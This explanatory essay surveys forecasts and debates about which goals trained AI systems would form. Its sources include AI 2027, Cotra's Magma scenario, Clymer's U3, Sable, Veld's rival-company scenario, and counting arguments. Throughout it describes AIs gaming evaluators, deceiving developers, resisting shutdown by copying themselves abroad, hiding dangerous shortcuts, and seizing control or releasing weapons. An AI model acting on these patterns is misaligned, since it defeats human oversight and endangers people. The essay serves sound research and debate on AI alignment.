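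A *proxy* is something that accompanied high scores in training but is not the score itself. Kokotajlo's example is a small neural network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Going for the corner had scored as well in training as going for the cheese, so the scores favored neither goal, and the network learned whichever was easier. Kokotajlo says that predicting which goal a network will find easier is "more an art than a science".

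A model trained on thousands of video games might similarly come to like rising numbers. If someone then added a score counter to its Slack workspace, it might neglect its work to raise the score, even if it knew the score had nothing to do with its training.

The drives in AI 2027 are based on Kokotajlo's argument that instrumentally convergent goals, such as knowledge and resources, are proxies that work in a wide range of settings. Training can keep reinforcing a habit of taking spare chips because they help with one research task after another, whereas going to the corner of a maze helps only while the cheese is there. Kokotajlo adds that highly repetitive situations are often traps, so a model might develop something like boredom.

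He also gives two objections. First, the Spec and its distorted versions are also decent proxies for the score, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a drive for resources instead. Second, knowledge and resources are only two of the many proxies a model could learn, and he has no way to measure which ones it would learn.

The last group contains all other goals. Agent-3 might pick up goals from science fiction about AI, or reason its way to an ideology, as some people do after taking up philosophy. If there is an objective morality, a clever enough AI might discover and obey it. Agent-3 might also end up with almost any simple goal, because a model that wanted anything at all would have a reason to perform well in training. Nearly all possible goals belong in this group, but it is hard to explain why training would produce any particular one.

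A reader of *What goals will AIs have?* drew a distinction between goals and principles that applies across its whole list. A model with a slightly wrong goal for the world might do enormous damage, because power and resources would help it achieve that goal. A slightly wrong principle, such as a mistaken idea of honesty, would be a serious flaw but would not by itself give the model a reason to seek power. Kokotajlo agreed that this was important but thought it would be easier to settle after narrowing the list. If models follow the Spec, for example, the Spec determines whether they have goals or principles.

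### Mixtures of goals

Agent-3 could have several of these goals. In a *weighted compromise*, it would pursue two at once and trade them off, like someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity and spends a few evenings a year deciding where to send it. In an *if-else compromise*, the situation would determine which goal it pursued. Kokotajlo gives the example of a man who thinks of himself as an altruist but works only on his career, until he passes a child drowning in a pond and is willing to make a large sacrifice to save her.

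Kokotajlo imagines an Agent-3 that pursues high scores in 95% of circumstances, having persuaded itself that this is usually the best way to follow the Spec. In the other 5%, the Spec clearly requires or forbids something, and Agent-3 obeys even if that lowers its score. OpenBrain would have trouble detecting this, because the obvious tests of obedience use cases that the Spec clearly covers, and Agent-3 obeys in those cases.

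The two kinds of compromise lead to different behaviour. A company that weighed disaster relief against profit would give some money to relief every year and perhaps plan for the next flood. One that cared about disasters only when the victims were nearby would do neither, but might stop all its other work to help when a flood hit its area.

Kokotajlo also doubts that the goals would stay the same in very strange situations. Two friends who say they share the same values can disagree sharply about odd thought experiments in a philosophy class, and a film one of them saw the night before might change that friend's answer. AI systems might likewise have consistent goals in familiar work but become unpredictable, though still highly competent, in situations very unlike their training.

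### The odds

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland estimated how likely each row below was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. They also asked three chatbots for fun, but Kokotajlo says the team doesn't take those answers seriously.

| What Agent-3 would want | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
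| What the developers meant | 15% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| Proxies, including instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| An if-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% | 75% | No figure | 80% |
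| A weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% | 80% | No figure | 50% |

The figures can add up to more than 100% because several goals can matter at once. Each author's first six figures total 250% or 260%, so each expected two or three of those goals to feature prominently. They disagreed considerably about which ones, with Kokotajlo giving reward-seeking 50% and Larsen giving it 5%. Lifland thought the Spec was nearly as likely to feature as proxies, which is not a confident forecast of disobedience.

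AI 2027 gives Agent-3 a heavily distorted version of the Spec, an outcome that received estimates of 70%, 40% and 50%. It gives Agent-4 proxies and instrumentally convergent goals, but the table has no odds for Agent-4. The nearest row is about Agent-3 and received 50%, 80% and 50%. Lifland later recalled 10% or 20% for the story's version, in which Agent-4 wants convergent goals for their own sake. That is compatible with his 50% here because the row covers every kind of proxy, even a liking for rising numbers.

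The categories also overlap. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, speculates that today's models seek the appearance of success and that much of this behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that performed well in training. Such a model would belong partly under reinforcement and partly under proxies.

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents the goals document as justifying AI 2027's assumption that superhuman AIs will not have the values their developers intended. The table can't justify this on its own, because no row gives the probability that Agent-3 is misaligned overall. Lifland gave a more modest account on AXRP, saying that misalignment was probably in the story because it was the team's median view when they began, and that such a view is hard to change. The team worked out each model's goals at a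 whiteboard. Listing the possible goals was the closest they came to estimating the chance that alignment would succeed.

### People and companies as a guide

Kokotajlo bases much of his case for distortion on people and human organisations, which are powerful general agents that already exist. He compares Agent-3 with a company that has a lofty humanitarian mission and with an employee who thinks of himself as a good person. The company earns market rewards for profits and good publicity, the employee earns approval from colleagues, and Agent-3 earns scores. Each also has stated goals that may conflict with what earns the reward.

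When that happens, the goals can change outright, as when someone quietly stops believing in a cause. They can also keep their wording while their meaning changes. An employee who learns that arguing about the mission annoys his managers may stop thinking about it and say that he likes to stay out of office politics. A young engineer who considers the American military unethical may judge it less harshly after a lucrative offer from a defence contractor. According to Kokotajlo, company managers usually end up ruling out whatever clearly conflicts with the mission, then choosing what brings the most profit, power or prestige.

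He also acknowledges that none of this might happen, because training might be unable to move the model from its existing goals to others that would score higher. The model would then become more capable while keeping the goals it started with, which would be good if alignment training had given it the right ones.

The comparison to an employee supports the prediction of distorted goals better than the prediction of new drives. An employee who drifts from the mission towards promotion and a bigger house probably wanted status and comfort before he took the job. Agent-3 has no such history, so unless it absorbed similar wants from human writing, training would have to create them, and the analogy doesn't show that training can do this.

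OpenBrain also has more control over Agent-3 than a board has over its company. It can repeat a stage of training, change the tasks, or put copies in the same situation a thousand times and compare what they do. Nobody can do this with an employee who has lost faith in the mission. But whether OpenBrain uses this control depends on its managers, and Kokotajlo assumes that they want to believe Agent-3 is safe and will be satisfied unless they see conclusive evidence that it isn't.

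One reader of the forum version argued that any forecast has to include such corrections. Developers will easily notice many forms of cheating on tests and have good reason to stop them. They may find drives for knowledge or resources harder to notice, and have less incentive to remove them. If so, correction would remove some competing tendencies but leave the drives in AI 2027 in place. Kokotajlo first replied that he was asking only about the default outcome, before anyone intervened. After talking to Lifland, he added that this was an oversimplification, since in practice the question in the document was partly about the corrections too.

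Reward-seeking is another difficulty for the analogy. Kokotajlo takes the fact that so few people resemble drug addicts as evidence against reward-seeking. But he says the equivalent for a company is an obsession with its share price or short-term profits, and wonders whether this describes most corporations. If it does, companies are evidence for reward-seeking even though people are evidence against it, and the comparison doesn't settle which of them Agent-3 would resemble.

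### Power as a habit

Appendix K cites Alex Turner on how an AI might go from seeking power as a means to seeking it as an end. His argument also explains how training might create a new drive. Writing on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, he argues that people will set up AIs to complete tasks reliably on their own, and that training will reinforce whatever gets the tasks done. Many tasks involve gaining some power. When the AI completes these tasks by gaining power, training repeatedly strengthens the parts of the network that sought it. Turner concludes that there is "a decent chance" those parts seek power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit. Elsewhere he calls this "likely".

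The argument depends on the scorer being unable to tell motives apart. Rewarding a model for taking extra chips could strengthen either its motive to complete the task or a drive to take chips.

In earlier work, Turner studied power-seeking as a way for an agent to achieve its goals. Turner (2022) formally defined power-seeking and showed that optimal policies, the best ways to act for a given reward, tend to seek power. Most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and he extended the results to many other decision-making procedures. His later argument is about habits left over from training, which an AI could have without any long-term goal.

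Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Turner's post *Intrinsic power-seeking* that he saw no difference between the behavior it described and ordinary instrumental convergence. He argued that keeping some savings or buying a little extra computing power is sensible for an agent that might receive any sort of task, just as people buy insurance they will probably never use. He added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Muscles contract when signaled, and nobody concludes that they want to contract for its own sake. Another reader passed on Turner's answer that the AI would be seeking power without any broader plan that called for it, but Gwern said he didn't understand this.

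The difference would show in a case like the two-page summary, where extra chips wouldn't help with the task. A third reader thought that an AI that sought power even then would still be doing so instrumentally, with a bias towards seeking too much because seeking power had worked so often before. That weaker claim would be enough to explain an Agent-3 that hoards chips.

A habit of claiming chips would not be enough to explain Agent-4, which deceives OpenBrain for months so that it can build a successor that serves Agent-4's own aims. The missing step, as Lifland described it on AXRP, is that the AI has a number of competing drives, becomes capable enough to reflect on them, and asks how to reconcile them, much as people do in philosophy. In the story, instrumentally convergent goals become its main aim.

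That step needs more argument than it gets. *AI Goals Forecast* lists moral reflection as one way an AI might arrive at goals in the "other" category, and people who reflect on their values reach many different conclusions. AI 2027's partial answer is that Agent-4 can gather resources first and decide later what it wants them for. This would explain why an undecided AI seeks power, but it assumes that the AI cares enough about its future conclusions to work against its developer for their sake.

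### What the authors have said since

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario about competing superhuman AIs assumed that alignment was "slightly easier" than in AI 2027, which the team listed as one of the minor differences between the two stories.

Kokotajlo still treats the problem as unsolved. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a future in which about ten AI minds, some running as a million copies, decide almost everything. He said that nobody currently gets to choose those minds' values because nobody has worked out how to specify them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a later interview, recorded in July 2026, in which he argued for roughly a decade of slower and more open development, partly to allow time to solve alignment.

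In August 2026, Lifland told AXRP that he was "just generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. He had worked on a very simple model in which success depends on how good a company's leaders are at making decisions and how much computing power the company uses for alignment, compared with what it would use for racing ahead. He doubted that a more elaborate model would help much until someone worked out which goals a particular training process could produce and how strongly developers could select among them.

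## Other stories about workforces of AI copies

Ajeya Cotra told a similar story in *Without specific countermeasures*, nearly three years before AI 2027. She did not settle which goals training would produce, but argued that the copies would probably try to seize control whether they wanted high scores or almost anything else.

### Alex and Magma

In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma wants a model that can do any research job a scientist can do at a computer. The model, Alex, receives an image of a screen and responds with keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then trains Alex by reinforcement learning on tasks as varied as competition maths, StarCraft, programming and business advice. The rewards come from human evaluators or from a measure they trust, such as the score in a game. Cotra calls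 this method *human feedback on diverse tasks*. She chose it because companies already used every part of it in 2022, so Magma would need a bigger model and harder tasks but no new technique.

Magma's evaluators mark Alex down for illegal or immoral advice, and in some games Alex gets far fewer points for winning by cheating unnoticed than for losing honestly. When the staff find bad behaviour, they add tasks that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalise Alex for doing so, and use new examples to check that the behaviour has stopped. Cotra expects this to fix nearly everything that would stop a company from selling the model, such as prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's whole codebase. Alex eventually passes every safety test Magma can devise.

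Cotra's conclusion assumes that Magma keeps building more powerful models, that its training method works well enough to produce a model that can automate science, and that Magma takes only the obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She finds the assumption about the training method plausible, but adopts the other two only to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent one.

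She also calls the exact scenario very unlikely. In 2022 she expected slower progress and more specialised models, which companies would keep training for years while customers used them. But she thought there was a more than 5% chance that AI that could transform the world would arrive within ten years, and that the sooner it came, the more its training would look like Alex's.

### Playing the training game

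Cotra mainly argues that Magma's training rewards Alex for looking good to its evaluators, which isn't always the same as doing what they want.

The argument begins with Alex's *situational awareness*, Cotra's term for a model's understanding of what it is, who controls it and how its actions affect them. A laboratory mouse may have some idea that people control its surroundings, but it knows nothing about the experiment. A dog can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Cotra thinks Alex would have far more situational awareness than either, and at least as much as an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks. Alex wouldn't need brilliant insight to develop it. Magma wants Alex to do machine learning research, so it has to understand how companies train models, and it can read about its own design.

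The evaluators also make mistakes, some of which Alex can predict. In one of Cotra's examples, Alex works on Magma's supply chain and can improve day-to-day efficiency by leaving the company more exposed to a rare shortage. The evaluators will notice the efficiency but probably not the exposure, so this plan would score higher than a sturdier one that would serve Magma better. In a starker example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet about it. Cotra thinks it would be very surprising if Magma's engineers had no mistaken beliefs of this kind.

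So Alex often knows both which answer is right and which will please its evaluators. When the two differ, the pleasing answer earns more reward, and training strengthens whatever led Alex to give it. Over thousands of tasks, this favours a general strategy of working out what the evaluators will reward and doing it, which includes being honest and harmless whenever the evaluators would notice if it weren't. Cotra calls this strategy *playing the training game*.

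Alex isn't confused about honesty, as Agent-3 is in AI 2027. It knows what Magma wants and departs from it when that pays.

Better evaluation makes it harder for Alex to game its training but doesn't prevent it. Cotra considers the obvious improvements in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her story. Magma could have well-informed people judge how Alex treats less informed ones. For example, sixth-graders might judge how honest it is with third-graders, ninth-graders how honest it is with sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might then learn that someone wiser is always watching, but it would know that the series has to stop at the best evaluators Magma can hire, and it could aim to please them. Magma could also ask Alex to justify its answers. That should work well in maths, where people can check a proof, and less well in economics, where clever people find many bad arguments convincing. Or Magma could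 set traps, which would make Alex warier of anything that looked like an opportunity. Cotra accepts that measures like these would improve Alex's everyday behaviour.

Suppose an honest Alex scores the same as a game-playing one on 9,980 tasks out of 10,000 and lower on the other 20. Magma would have to find and correct all 20 just for the two to tie, and even then training on those scores would not favor the honest one.

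Cotra worries about where this strategy leads once people can't follow what Alex is doing. The behavior described so far isn't very alarming, because society copes with similar behavior in people. As Cotra notes, students flatter their teachers and consultants flatter their clients.

### Why she expects Alex to seize control

Magma runs hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies, which design better chips, write better training software and earn money. Magma uses all of this to run more copies and improve them. Cotra compares this workforce to a civilisation inside a datacentre, running ahead of the human one. Magma's researchers are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward the copies based on crude measures such as whether profits are rising.

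If Alex wants reward, it can't always get the maximum while people control its scores. Training works only if better behaviour can still earn a higher score, so Magma can't give full marks every time, and people sometimes score things wrongly. If Alex controlled its own scores, it could always get full marks. Early on, an attempt to take control of them would almost certainly fail. As the copies improve, success becomes more likely, and at some point trying has a higher expected reward than carrying on as before.

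In an invented example, Alex scores an average of 80 points out of 100 by going along with Magma, 100 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. Attempting a takeover then has the higher expected score once the chance of success passes 80%. If Magma instead scores a failed attempt at minus 100, the threshold rises to 90%. The penalty makes Alex wait longer without weakening its motive to take control. Cotra expects Magma's reaction to any early warning sign to have this effect. Staff would penalise the behaviour they caught and see less of it afterwards, but the model would have become more patient.

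It isn't obvious what "reward" would mean to Alex. It might care about the number in Magma's records, about people choosing to enter that number, or about people believing that it does good work. Cotra thinks that under most of these readings, a powerful enough Alex would get the most reward by taking control of the records, the people or what the people see. She stresses that this would happen because training had worked well, since Alex learned to get high scores in many kinds of situations and continues to do so in a new one. So she doesn't expect the problem to shrink as models get better at applying what they learned, though many ordinary safety problems do.

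Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would want something else. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people ended up wanting money, company and prestige. Alex might likewise end up with a mixture of motives that nobody intended. She suggests that drives such as understanding parts of the world better and finishing tasks faster would have raised its scores early in training, and AI 2027 later gave Agent-4 similar drives. Whatever the copies wanted, they would be more likely to get it if Magma couldn't retrain them or switch them off. This half of her argument depends mostly on that point, which is instrumental convergence again.

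Cotra also considers an Alex that sincerely wants to help people. Training would weaken that wish, as it would weaken obedience to the Spec, whenever real help displeased an evaluator. Alex might instead keep the wish and learn to do whatever scored well, but then it would behave just like a hostile Alex in the lab, and Magma couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. She thinks a wish to help is more likely than an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, because helping people also scored well at the start, but she sees no reason to count on it.

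### Does training make a model want reward?

The first half of Cotra's argument depends on Alex aiming for a high score. Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) disputed that idea in the same month. Turner argues that reward is a number the training software uses to adjust a network, and that nothing about the procedure makes that number the network's goal. If Alex repaired a program by thinking about the program, a high score makes it more likely to think about programs. The thought "this will raise my score" gets stronger only if Alex had that thought and acted on it.

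This seems right as a description of training, and it shows that training a model with reward isn't enough to make it want reward. But Cotra could give a fairly good reply. Alex understands its training in detail, so it is likely to think about its score at least some of the time, and some of those thoughts would earn it points it would otherwise miss. Whether such thoughts come to dominate depends on how often that happens and on what Alex already cares about by then. If Alex had spent a year of training coming to care about working code before it understood who was grading it, the habit of thinking about scores would form late and might stay weak.

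Even a model that cared only about code could have a reason to play the training game, because Magma will change it if it gets low scores, and the changed model might care about something else. The kind version of Cotra's Alex has the same reason. But this reason applies only to a model that already cares about what happens after its training, and Turner's point gives no reason to expect that either. Someone who accepts Turner's point should therefore be less sure that Alex would deceive anyone in the lab. That doesn't mean Alex would be safe, and Turner later argued that training may reinforce a habit of seeking power.

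Other people told Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so training would settle on it even if gaming the evaluators scored slightly better. She wasn't convinced. It seemed fragile to her to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex, yet fall short in exactly the way most convenient for people. Her answer is fair if honesty reliably lowers the score, but weaker if honesty and a high score rarely conflict, because watching for those conflicts might not be worth the extra effort.

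Another objection is that few people are psychopaths, so perhaps few models would be willing to do serious harm. Cotra answers that a population under the near-total control of another group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel. She compares an Alex that willingly left people in charge to a hostage with Stockholm syndrome. The comparison assumes that the copies have interests of their own that clash with Magma's, which someone who expects training to produce an obedient Alex would deny. Her reply still works against people who accept that a model's aims would be wrong but think moral rules would hold it back.

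Cotra said she would have more faith in claims that training is biased towards honesty if researchers repeatedly made correct predictions about other training biases, in many different areas. For example, they might take a model that can recognise red objects and choose training that rewards it for approaching them. Before running the training, they would predict that the model will approach purple objects instead, because training is biased in that direction. She thought she could learn little else from experiments on the models of 2022, because those models weren't aware enough of their situation to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship is dangerous.

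Everyday good behaviour wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If Magma's staff train out one fault after another until they find no more, optimists will conclude that the method works, and pessimists will conclude that Alex has learned what the staff test for. Cotra expected both camps to keep citing the same evidence for years.

### U3 and Sable

Cotra tries to say what would probably happen under her assumptions. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, meant to describe a worst case, and he says it isn't a forecast. In his story, a model called U3 automates research at its parent company and becomes superintelligent. It secretly gains control of the company's computer systems, undermines the safety measures and spreads to rival countries. Then it provokes a war between major powers and releases biological weapons. The few survivors live in places that U3 manages.

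U3 pursues control from start to finish. The story is a worst case, and the author chose this goal as a premise. The story can therefore show what a company could lose if its research staff turned out to be many copies of one hostile model. It isn't evidence that training would make the model hostile, so it would be a mistake to count it as a third independent forecast alongside AI 2027 and Cotra's story.

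In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident about how their story ends but say little about what their AI specifically wants. The AI, Sable, belongs to a company called Galvanic. It remembers what it has learned from one task to the next, reasons mostly in something like AI 2027's neuralese, and gets more capable the more chips it runs on at once. It is more like one mind with many trains of thought than a staff of researchers. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous math problems, and during that run Sable begins to plan for itself.

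They give their explanation in the chapters before the story. Training a model to solve hard problems also trains it not to give up when something blocks the way, and a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles behaves as if it has a goal. It is much harder to say what that goal is. They make the same comparison with evolution as Cotra, and add that humans were selected for having descendants but invented contraception, and were selected for finding energy-rich food but invented calorie-free sweeteners. They expect an AI's preferences to be at least as far from what its developers intended, and they don't think anyone could predict them. Sable has uses for the world that don't include people, though it doesn't hate them.

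Cotra uses the comparison with evolution as a fallback, in case Alex turns out not to want reward. The comparison makes up most of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, so their argument depends more on whether it fits. Evolution had no intentions and never checked its results, while Galvanic's engineers, like OpenBrain's, can test a model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this wouldn't help enough, because engineers can see only how the model behaves and would be correcting its behaviour, not its preferences. Cotra makes much the same objection about Magma. Both objections give a reason why a hidden bad motive could survive correction, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one.

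### Several companies, several collectives

In the stories so far, one AI has no serious AI rivals, but Steven Veld's January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph. In this scenario, Agent-4 resists its shutdown. OpenBrain's models turn out much as they do in AI 2027, but its competitors' models don't, because those companies train and check them differently.

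NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, updates the software that dispenses medicines in a network of hospitals. It removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. Neuro-2 knew that an overdose was possible and told nobody, though it wasn't plotting against anyone. Veld explains that training had rewarded speed the most and had never included the conditions in those hospitals, so nothing had corrected the habit. It is the same kind of mistake as claiming chips for a two-page summary.

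Elaris keeps its model's reasoning in readable text for longer than the others, although this slows its research. Its early honesty training also happens to succeed. So when a later model's aims begin to drift, the model tells the truth about itself, and the staff notice and correct it before building the next one. Veld argues that honesty can preserve itself from one model to the next, just as Agent-4's aims do, though he calls the process brittle. OpenBrain devotes 3% of its computing power to safety and Elaris 7%, while NeuroMorph goes from 4% to 9% after finding that Neuro-2 had been hiding its shortcuts.

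Veld thinks that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one gets alignment right, but also that at least one gets it wrong. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of success, there would be about a 66% chance of at least one aligned model and about a 97% chance of at least one misaligned one. Real companies copy each other's methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and both figures would be lower. Veld adds that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

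Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it sends a copy of itself to DeepCent in China, where a misaligned model called Deep-1 already runs most of the research. The two have different aims and don't trust each other, and each would betray the other if it could win alone. But they form a single organisation from hundreds of thousands of copies of both, because neither could hold out alone against the United States.

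Here the AIs work together because they need each other, as two small firms might merge to survive against a large one, whereas the copies in AI 2027 do so largely because they are so alike. A collective formed out of need wouldn't have to share weights or goals, and it would last only as long as its members needed each other.

The American government uses Elara-3, which is aligned, and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 has the advantage of telling the truth, but Agent-4 is cleverer and less scrupulous, and the human experts can't tell from the results which to believe. The President decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 is running elsewhere, and more than a dozen governments start to use it.

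Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They could wait and gather strength, but Elara-3 has more computing power and would soon overtake them, so they offer a deal. They care little about Earth and will leave it alone in return for most of the resources in space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. People survive and spread through the galaxy, but with only a quarter of the resources they might have had.

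The deal is possible only because these AIs want resources, which they can split, and most resources are far from Earth. An AI that wanted, for example, to run human affairs in its own way would have had much less to offer. The deal also depends on the balance of power. In AI 2027's race ending, the AI has no opponent left that is strong enough to make sparing people worthwhile.

In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty, all within a few months, feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He also concedes that AI 2027's slowdown ending is flawed, because Agent-4 just "rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. One reader objects that Veld gives the public too much credit, and that the hospital deaths would make headlines for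 a day and then be forgotten.

Veld says the events are what he thinks most likely after he changed AI 2027's starting conditions, but he kept its dates for comparison. He thought the deal near the end of the story could plausibly hold or fail, and he had it hold largely because a world war was harder to model.

### What AI 2040 takes for granted

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a recommendation, but it still has to assume something about what AI workers would want, because it calls for putting billions of them to work on alignment and other problems in the 2030s.

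Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, gives his own reading of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He describes today's AIs as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. He expects they may become gradually less aligned on the way to superintelligence. They will act more independently, stick to secret plans better, and have options unlike any in their training. They may also draw strange conclusions from what they have learned. The plan holds AIs at the level of the most gifted people for about a decade. Alexander thinks AIs at that level might be only partway through this decline in alignment, and so not completely hostile.

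The plan doesn't depend on this. It relies on keeping the AIs in guarded datacentres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching them. If some escaped anyway, people would be ready to trade with them instead of treating them purely as enemies. One of the first jobs is to get the AIs to do honest research on alignment rather than pretend to. The plan therefore doesn't need to settle whether the copies would want reward, resources or something stranger, as long as they can't yet escape and do much about it.

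### The stories side by side

| Story | Training | Source of the drive | Role of the copies | Does the author call it a prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027 | Mostly automatic scoring of long tasks | Habits that helped on many tasks become aims | OpenBrain's research staff | Yes, though not in every detail |
| Cotra's story of Alex | Human feedback on diverse tasks | The score itself, or motives that once raised it | Research for Magma in many fields | No; very unlikely in this exact form |
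| Clymer's story of U3 | Reinforcement learning | Chosen as part of a worst case | Research at U3's parent company | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable | Training to solve hard problems | Persistence, with aims nobody can foresee | Many trains of thought in one mind | Only the ending |
| Veld's story of rival AIs | Differs by company | Depends on each company's training and checks | Rival research staffs, two of which merge | His view of what is most likely, given the changed setup |
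| AI 2040 | Existing methods at first, under agreed limits | Left open; alignment may slip as ability grows | Research on alignment and other problems | No; a recommendation |

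## The case that such drives would not form

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI like Sable would end up with aims nobody chose, partly because so many different aims would lead to good behaviour in training. This is called a *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out a simple version. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them would let people survive. Unless we have good reason to think training picks out that fraction, we should expect the AI's goal to fall outside it.

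### Counting possible goals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), disputed one argument for expecting *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to the argument, from a report by AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to score well. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope argued that similar reasoning would prove neural networks can't learn to add.

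Suppose a network has to learn to add two single digits. There are 100 possible problems, and every answer is between 0 and 18. The developers train it on 90 of the problems until it gets all 90 right. It could answer the other ten in 19<sup>10</sup> ways, or about six trillion, and only one of those ways gets all ten right. If every way were equally likely, the network would almost certainly get at least one wrong.

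Belrose and Pope use a real case in which the odds look far worse. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible ones, and it still learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that fail on new problems, by rewarding them for getting the training examples right and other examples wrong. These networks had weights quite close to those of good ones, but ordinary training did not produce them.

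Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat all the possible outcomes as equally likely. The six faces of a die are equally likely because people make dice that way, but if every position a die could come to rest in were equally likely, dice would often stop on a corner. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a proper count wouldn't predict failure at arithmetic. Training sets a network's weights, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, if a program has to be exactly a million characters long, one that memorises the training answers and makes up the rest might need half its length for a table. A rule for addition takes one line, and the other characters can be anything, so far more programs of that length add correctly than memorise. Counting this way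 favours simple behaviour, and Byrnes regards the counting argument and the argument from simplicity as two versions of the same argument.

Byrnes thinks goals differ from sums because once a model can plan and understands its situation, almost any goal gives it a reason to answer correctly until training is over. Training scores can't distinguish between these goals, and there are many more harmful goals than helpful ones. But he assumes that the model can already deceive people and plan far ahead. He accepts that counting gives negligible evidence if other reasons rule out that kind of scheming, and that deception takes extra computation because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the lie.

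Byrnes's reply answers the comparison with arithmetic but leaves open how much weight each goal should get. Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a good guess is easy to make. The same commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a network was trained on a video game that always placed a coin at the right-hand end. The network learned to go right and ignore the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. That network was far too simple to scheme, so Byrnes could accept the result without changing his mind.

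If Belrose and Pope are right, Yudkowsky and Soares lose much of their reason for expecting Sable's aims to be hostile. AI 2027 is less affected because its forecast rests on what training rewards. It predicts a drive for chips because claiming chips raised the score on one task after another. AI 2027 cites Turner's work on power-seeking, and Turner also rejects counting arguments in a memo he wrote as TurnTrout.

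One test would be to train the same model ten times from different random starting weights. If it developed ten different hidden aims, that would count against Belrose and Pope's argument, because training would seem to be picking more or less at random from many possible aims. If it developed the same aim every time, good or bad, the number of possible aims wouldn't matter.

### Habits that need not add up to a plan

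Belrose and Pope make another objection, which challenges AI 2027 more seriously. They think that people who worry about scheming imagine a mind that stores its goal separately from a general engine that can pursue any goal. Such an engine would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it was useful for another. They expect training to produce a collection of habits instead, each suited to particular circumstances. Saying that the AI has a goal may be a convenient way to describe these habits, but the goal would not be their cause.

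On this view, a copy of Agent-3 that claims idle chips has learned to look for chips at the start of a research task. It may also have learned to flatter its manager and leave out failed experiments. An employee can have all these bad habits without plotting to take over the company. The scenario would then fail at the point where Agent-4 reflects on its many drives, works out what would serve them, and starts building a successor.

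Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for possible treatment plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think a more powerful version, choosing from millions of plans, would find ones that fool the part of the system that estimates this risk, rather than blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. For example, it might pick a plan that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. A system can search very hard for a high score on an internal measure without pursuing anything sensible in the outside world.

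The hospital system is weak evidence about Agent-4, though. It only chooses among plans that another model wrote, which doesn't make it better at planning. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 on long projects in which early steps are useful only if later ones follow, so Agent-4 would learn the habit of planning.

AI 2027 also doesn't depend on a goal slot, since the drives it describes are only learned tendencies. A chess program doesn't want to win in the human sense, but anyone who expects it to give up its queen for nothing will lose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made much the same point about chess computers, and Belrose and Pope cite him in support of their argument. Belrose later wrote that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

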